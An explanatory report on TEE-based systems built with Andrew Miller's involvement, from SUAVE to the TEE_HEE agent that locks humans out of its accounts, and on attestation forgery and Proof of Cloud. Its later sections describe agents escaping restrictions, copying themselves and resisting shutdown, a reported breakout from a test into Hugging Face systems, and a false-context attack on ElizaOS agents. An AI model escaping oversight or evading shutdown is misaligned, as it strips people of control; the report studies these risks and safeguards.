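Anyone who assembles an Ethereum block can see pending trades and insert their own ahead of them, which gives the original traders a worse price. Flashbots runs services meant to prevent this, but users have to trust the operator with their trades. SUAVE, the subject of Miller's June 2023 talk, was a plan to replace that operator with smart contracts running in TEEs. Many organisations could then run the service, and anyone who disliked an auction's rules could copy its contract and change them.

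Miller gave the talk less than a year after the Secret disclosure, and he compared TEEs to a castle to answer doubts about their security. In good times people work in the open fields, and when attackers come they retreat to the fortress. The open fields are a network like Secret, where anyone may run a TEE at home. The fortress is MPC or a similar method, and admitting only approved cloud companies is a compromise between the two. A system could move between these arrangements, for instance by shutting out home machines when a new flaw appeared. Miller conceded that this would not persuade everyone who disliked TEEs.

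The plan's weakness is that a retreat protects only secrets that attackers have not already taken. Secret froze new registrations quickly once its developers heard from the researchers, but the flaw had been public for almost two months. Miller gave a better argument on the podcast, which applies to Flashbots in particular. A trade needs to stay secret for only about 20 seconds, until it is in a block. He doubted that a chip maker or government with a hidden way into TEEs would risk exposing it to skim money from trades. He said that if TEEs were not good enough for this, they had no chance of protecting secrets that must last for years.

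Miller also expected developers to use TEEs whether or not anyone approved, because they are faster and easier than zero-knowledge proofs. He said he would push against that if he could. At Flashbots, he has put much of his effort into explaining the pitfalls of TEEs, including in Sirrah, a tutorial project that rebuilds Ekiden's main ideas in simple form.

### Permission to post once

Teleport brought back the idea behind DelegaTEE. When people let an outside app post from their X account, the app can also delete posts, follow accounts and change the profile picture. With Teleport, the user gives that permission to a program in a TEE, which uses it more narrowly. In the first version, built by Xinyuan Sun and Ryan MacArthur, the user could create a link that let whoever received it make one post from the account.

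Azuki, a brand of digital collectibles, used the system in a magic show livestreamed on YouTube. Its character Bobu performed a trick in which audience volunteers' accounts all posted a message. *TEE-enabled Social Games*, by Sun, MacArthur and colleagues, explains how the team limited the program to one post per volunteer. The TEE kept the login permissions, and a smart contract counted each use so that nobody could restart the program and post again. The team published the code, the attestation and a way to check which programs had been answering at the show's web address.

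They said the system was meant to stop a hacker or a curious administrator from collecting the permissions, or an organiser from sending "just one more post". They did not claim that it would stop a government. Nobody had audited the prototype, and it relied on an outside company for blockchain data. The owner of the show's developer account at X could also have stopped the trick by withdrawing the app's access. These risks were tolerable for a magic show because volunteers could cancel the permission and delete the post afterwards.

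Zero-knowledge proofs could not have replaced the TEE here, because whoever produces the proof would need the login permission and could steal it. MPC could split the permission among several servers, but this would bring back the risk of collusion. The volunteers still owned their accounts. The makers of TEE_HEE set out to build a stricter version, which would move the password itself into the TEE and lock the owner out.

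### From a prototype to a proposed standard

In September 2024, Flashbots (2024) announced a demonstration of dstack, a prototype by Miller that helps developers run ordinary packaged software in TEEs. The prototype had fewer than 1,000 lines of code. Phala, one of the four platforms in the *SGXonerated* review, later joined the work. At a Flashbots event in November 2025, Wenfeng Wang of Phala Cloud presented lessons from dstack's key management, which uses a blockchain to govern the keys that programs in TEEs receive. This addresses the weakness in Secret's update process, where the developers' signature alone could unlock the data.

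In June 2025, Miller was still raising doubts about the hardware. The programme of a meeting in San Francisco that month lists him with a question about Intel's decision to drop a safeguard when it moved SGX from personal computers to servers (Flashbots, 2025). The safeguard used a tree of hashes to detect tampering with memory outside the processor. He also gave a short talk there on OAuth3, which extends the idea of limited account permissions to AI agents.

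The November event in Buenos Aires included a session by Miller and a speaker listed only as Jason on ERC-733, a draft standard for using TEEs alongside Ethereum. The blockchain would keep the public record and the TEEs would do the private or heavy computing, much as in Ekiden. According to Flashbots' *TEE.salon @ Buenos Aires 6th Edition (11/18/2025)* (2025), the aim was to let applications and AI agents rely on such services without trusting a custodian again. The programme lists "Sparsity" beside both names, but this does not establish that Miller works there. It also lists him for a second conversation that day, with no organisation beside his name.

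## AI agents with accounts of their own

In 2024 an X account called Truth Terminal, which posted the output of a language model, became famous for promoting a joke cryptocurrency named $GOAT. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (Marino and Juels, 2026) reports that the account's own holding rose above $1 million. A human operator copied the model's replies onto X and could have edited them, left some out or written others, so followers could not tell how much of what they read came from the model.

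Six people from Teleport and the AI company Nous Research built TEE_HEE to remove that doubt. Their code repository dates from 29 October 2024 (Ecosyste.ms, 2024). They explained the project in *Setting Your Pet Rock Free*, a post on Nous Research's website that lists the six by username. Miller is "socrates1024", and The MEV Letter, a weekly reading list on Flashbots' forum, also uses that name in its credit for the post. The post doesn't identify who wrote which parts, so its bolder claims can be attributed only to the group.

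They called this the "mechanical turk problem", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. A developer's promise not to interfere doesn't solve it, because people cannot prove they have forgotten a password.

### Why no human should be able to post

The argument's premise is that only someone who holds an account's secrets can act as that account. An Ethereum wallet has one secret, the private key. Locking people out of an X account means closing every way in, including the password, the email address that receives reset messages, a linked phone number, connected apps and devices that are still logged in.

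The next premise is that the program in the TEE creates the new secrets itself and shows them to nobody, including the person who runs the machine. Remote attestation then has to tie the published code to this particular account. TEE_HEE's attestation had four important parts:

- a hash of the virtual machine's software and start-up settings, which anyone can compare with a hash made from the published code;
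- a field filled in by the program, containing the name of the X account;
- the hardware configuration, which shows whether the machine's firmware is a version known to be secure;
- a chain of signatures leading back to Intel.

The account name in the attestation is the main evidence that no human could post as TEE_HEE. The published program requests an attestation with that name only after it has changed the password and closed the other ways into the account. If the hash matches, the program must already have locked the humans out when the chip signed the attestation.

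### How well the premises held

X runs the servers, so it could suspend TEE_HEE's account, delete posts or give someone else access without needing the password. The outside email provider could also have read a password reset message. The makers accepted that X was an awkward platform for an agent and suggested that platforms run part of their login systems in TEEs. The Ethereum wallet didn't have this weakness, because no company administers it.

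Seven days after launch, the program printed the account credentials to a log so that the administrator could recover the account or move it to a new agent. The attestation did not change, so a follower who checked it a month later would have had to read the code to learn that a human might now have the password. According to the post, the wallet's key never left the TEE, so the agent could keep exclusive control of the wallet for longer. But if the machine held the only copy of the key, the money would be lost if the machine were lost.

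The attestation was also useful only to the extent that people checked it. The post still has "TODO" in three places where it should direct readers to the attestation or the software images, although at the end it points to the code and the measurement.

The largest gap in TEE_HEE's protection was its language model, which ran outside the TEE. The makers listed the agent's memory, control loop, accounts and model as parts that a human might tamper with, and protected all of them except the model. Queries went through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, and the makers said they were trusting it. Anyone who could alter the model's replies before they reached the agent could have written TEE_HEE's posts without knowing its passwords.

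Exclusive control also doesn't require independent judgement. Humans wrote TEE_HEE's code and set it to post every 30 minutes. A program that posted the time every half hour could have an equally good attestation. Allen and colleagues distinguish "intelligence autonomy", acting on perception and learning instead of fixed rules, from "execution autonomy", resistance to tampering and shutdown. TEE_HEE had some protection against tampering but none against shutdown, since its makers could unplug the one machine it ran on.

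Exclusive control also does not make an agent behave well, because a TEE will run a fraudulent program exactly as written. Outsiders can manipulate even an honest agent without stealing its keys. Allen and colleagues cite an attack in which researchers planted false context for agents built with ElizaOS, a popular open-source toolkit, and triggered malicious transfers.

The post concludes that any AI without such an attestation is "just a sophisticated puppet". This overstates what the presence or absence of an attestation shows. An agent can act on its own without being able to prove it, and TEE_HEE's attestation ruled out only control by someone with the password.

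A dispute over a cryptocurrency called $TEE shows how easily people can overestimate what an attestation can prove. Speculators had linked the coin to the agent TEE_HEE. Phala, which helped develop the dstack software that the agent ran on, replied that the attestation made it easy to verify that there was no connection. The code could show that the agent neither issued nor controlled the coin, but not what the developers held in their own wallets.

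### Whether only a TEE will do

The makers also claimed that exclusive control is possible only with TEEs, not MPC, but this is wrong for a wallet. Servers can each hold a share of the private key and sign payments together without ever assembling it, so no human holds the key. As in HoneyBadgerMPC, the risk is that enough dishonest operators could pool their shares unnoticed.

So MPC gives exclusive control if too few operators collude, and a TEE gives it if the chip remains secure. The makers may have been thinking of the collusion problem that had pushed Miller towards hardware, but that is only a reason to prefer TEEs and doesn't prove that nothing else works. Their case was stronger for X. A normal login sends the whole password from one computer, so the MPC servers would also have to run the encrypted connection jointly.

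The two methods also work together. *TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be*, a post on Flashbots' forum that thanks Miller for feedback, shares his idea of running MPC servers in TEEs. It adds that people could then estimate the cost of collusion. A design by Phala and the company Fairblock creates an agent's key in a TEE and stores encrypted shares of it with an MPC network, which can release them under conditions set in advance. That would deal with the lost-wallet problem, but users would also have to trust the MPC network.

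Earlier in 2024, Miller had told Zero Knowledge that he preferred not to build extra trust assumptions such as TEEs into a protocol, but to have them available as additions that "can just attach to the side". TEE_HEE relied entirely on its TEE, so the whole claim would fail if the chip did.

### Forged attestations and proof of cloud

On 28 October 2025, researchers disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on the latest server TEEs. They extracted attestation signing keys from fully updated machines, and the attestations they forged passed Intel's checks at the highest level of trust. The attack requires physical access. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the cost at $1,000 and the time at 15 minutes.

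A forger could keep an agent's password on an ordinary laptop and still publish an attestation that it was locked in a TEE. TEE.fail came a year after TEE_HEE's launch and isn't evidence that TEE_HEE's makers cheated, but it gives people less reason to believe the next team that makes the same claim.

Flashbots responded that its products needed no changes. The researchers had attacked a laboratory copy of BuilderNet, Flashbots' system for assembling Ethereum blocks, while the real one runs only in approved clouds. Flashbots also blamed Intel's decision to drop stronger memory protection, a decision Miller had questioned that June. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, objected that these products are supposed to withstand physical access.

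Schneier's objection is the stronger one for AI agents. BuilderNet's guards keep strangers away from the machines, but the main threat to an agent is its operator, who may have the machine at home. Phala (2025) conceded on the day of the disclosure that attestation alone doesn't prove where a program is running.

The MEV Letter lists a post by Miller among the reactions to TEE.fail. About two weeks before the disclosure, he and his colleagues had published a possible remedy, *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025). *Proof of Cloud* uses a second source of evidence, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component that keeps its own record of the machine's state. The system links the TPM's evidence to the TEE's attestation and checks that both come from the same physical machine in a trusted data centre, because otherwise an operator could run the program in one place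 and present valid evidence from another. The researchers built it on Google Cloud servers with Intel's TDX, the type of TEE that TEE_HEE had used.

With this proof, followers could check that an agent's makers did not have the hardware at home. They would have to trust the cloud company instead, and someone would have to decide which companies qualify. The proof adds evidence to the compromise Miller proposed in 2023. Secret Network's developer, Secret Labs, also took up the idea and announced a Proof of Cloud consortium with Phala, Oasis and others. Three of the four platforms whose weaknesses Miller had helped expose were now working together on this one. The weakness remained in May 2026, when Flashbots warned that an operator could still produce a valid attestation from "an uncontrolled basement".

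### Proving each output instead

In December 2025, a group at Oxford proposed leaving the agent on an untrusted machine and proving where each of its outputs came from. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) gives every agent an identity document that lists its model, its tools and the kind of proof required for each. For a model reached over the internet, the proof is usually a notarised record of the encrypted connection, which shows that the provider sent the reply. Making this record typically takes less than three times as long as an ordinary request. The group tested the method on a trading agent that produced a proof for each of its decisions.

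The approach only partly addresses TEE_HEE's biggest gap. A follower could confirm that a post matched what OpenRouter had sent, but would still have to trust OpenRouter, because the framework assumes that outside services behave as specified. The developer could also keep the password and post without a proof, so readers would have to ignore any post without one. TEE_HEE's makers had mentioned a similar option, in which the agent signs its posts with its private key and only signed posts count.

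Grigor and colleagues described the pet-rock prototype as limited in scope. They acknowledged that in their own system the host can still delay or suppress outputs, and that an operator could mislead investors by publishing only an agent's successful trades, even if every proof was valid. They treat independence from the host as a goal for future work.

### Autonomy as a sales claim

Products sold as autonomous agents rarely offer either kind of proof. Grigor and colleagues looked at seven platforms and found that none met their standard. Four left the operator in control. They also cite reports of developers impersonating their own agents for money.

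In *Paper Agents, Paper Gains*, Yu, Zhao and Sui (2026) started with more than 1,900 AI-branded projects, found 1,035 that offered trading or investment, and chose ten for close study. Zhao is affiliated with IC3 and the blockchain company Ava Labs, while Yu and Sui work at Pantera Capital, a cryptocurrency investment firm.

Only three of the ten actively traded with pooled funds. Two followed passive strategies, and five gave advice or ran simulations. Yu and colleagues picked the ten for variety and size, so these proportions are not estimates for the whole market. Four of the ten had public wallets, but the researchers could not verify that any of the four was autonomous. A blockchain records what a wallet did but not whether a person or a program directed it, so this problem applies across the market.

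Contributors to ElizaOS said that language models "cannot trade well" without human insight, but buyers of agent funds' tokens had expected more. Together, 11 of these funds still had over $30 million in paper gains, while their token holders had lost $191.7 million overall. An attestation could have shown who was trading, but not whether the trades were good.

### Agents that nobody can shut down

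If TEE_HEE's makers had fully succeeded, nobody could have stopped the agent. The seven-day release and the ability to cut the power were flaws in the proof, but they were also the safeguards. The post describes both under the heading "Safety and Upgradeability".

Miller is one of 25 authors on IC3's survey of AI and cryptocurrency, first released in June 2026 and revised in August. In it, Allen and colleagues see value in attested execution because AI agents may be less constrained than people by promises, reputation or the law. A TEE's attestation can replace a promise to run certain code. If the code is secret, though, a customer learns from the attestation only that some unknown program ran correctly. The survey discusses having a language model inspect the secret code inside a TEE and publish a score tied to the code's hash. Nobody yet knows how well the model would resist code written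 to fool it.

In the survey, Allen and colleagues also warn of "unstoppable autonomous agents", which might have wallets, social media accounts and other tools. Someone could release one deliberately, or an ordinary agent could escape its restrictions and copy itself. The survey gives several reasons for concern. The length of tasks that agents can complete alone has doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws. Training can also give an agent a goal slightly different from the intended one, and almost any goal is easier to reach if the agent has more money and isn't switched off.

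Marino and Juels had made much of this argument in 2025, in the first version of their paper. They imagine an agent that is told to increase its cryptocurrency holdings and responds by starting a pyramid scheme run by a smart contract. A bank could freeze the account behind an ordinary fraud, but no one can delete the contract. If the agent itself runs on a decentralised network, there may be no machine to seize either. Their example of such a network is Oasis, the platform built from Ekiden.

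Their claim that blockchain accounts can never be frozen is overstated. Allen and colleagues note that Circle and Tether freeze their dollar-linked coins when sanctions require it, and such coins dominate the new payment systems for agents. An agent would have to avoid the most convenient money to keep its funds from being frozen.

Marino and Juels want developers to test agents' ability to use blockchains before release, build kill switches into smart contracts and extend fraud detection to agents. The survey adds spending caps, limits on how often an agent can transact, and circuit breakers that suspend an agent's permissions if it starts spending unusually fast. Reputation is a weak safeguard, according to the survey, because a bad review comes after the damage and an anonymous operator can start again under a new name.

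All of these protections are easier to add to an agent that someone still controls. If the agent has exclusive control of its accounts, the limits must be written into its code or the contract that holds the money before humans are locked out. A creator could also leave the limits out on purpose. Allen and colleagues leave open how anyone could reliably detect and shut down such an agent on infrastructure where no single party has the power to intervene. Applying the law is not simple either, because financial rules usually apply to an operator, and it may be unclear who that is.

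The survey's most reassuring statement is that agents cannot yet copy themselves onto outside machines. It rests on an April 2025 study by Black and colleagues, in which models managed many of the separate steps but failed to put them all together, and had particular trouble with identity checks. At the survey's rate of doubling, the tasks agents could handle would have become almost five times as long by the August 2026 revision.

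More recently, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident doesn't refute the survey, because breaking into someone else's machines is only part of the problem. An agent would also have to set up a working copy there and keep it running. But "out of reach" is too confident for a result that was 16 months old.

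### Miller on AI and computer security

After the attack on Canvas in May 2026, Miller told NPR Illinois that his main worry was that "attackers increase in velocity, but defenders are slow to adapt". Hackers were automating their research on targets and the messages they use to trick people, and he thought this might matter more than whether a system was centralised.

He wanted defenders to use AI "to aggressively audit" software and to apply formal methods, which prove mathematically that a program meets its specification. He cited Ethereum as a model more for its security practices than for its decentralisation. Those practices include paying people who report flaws and preparing early for quantum computers.

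The survey published that summer supports the concern but doesn't show who will win. AI agents devised attacks on a test set of smart contracts that would have stolen more than $4.6 million. Models were better at repairing flaws than exploiting them on one benchmark, but better at exploiting them on another. Allen and colleagues also note that AI had mostly helped to find particular attacks, which can show that a system is insecure but not that it is secure. They list as an open question whether AI can help produce the proofs Miller was asking for.
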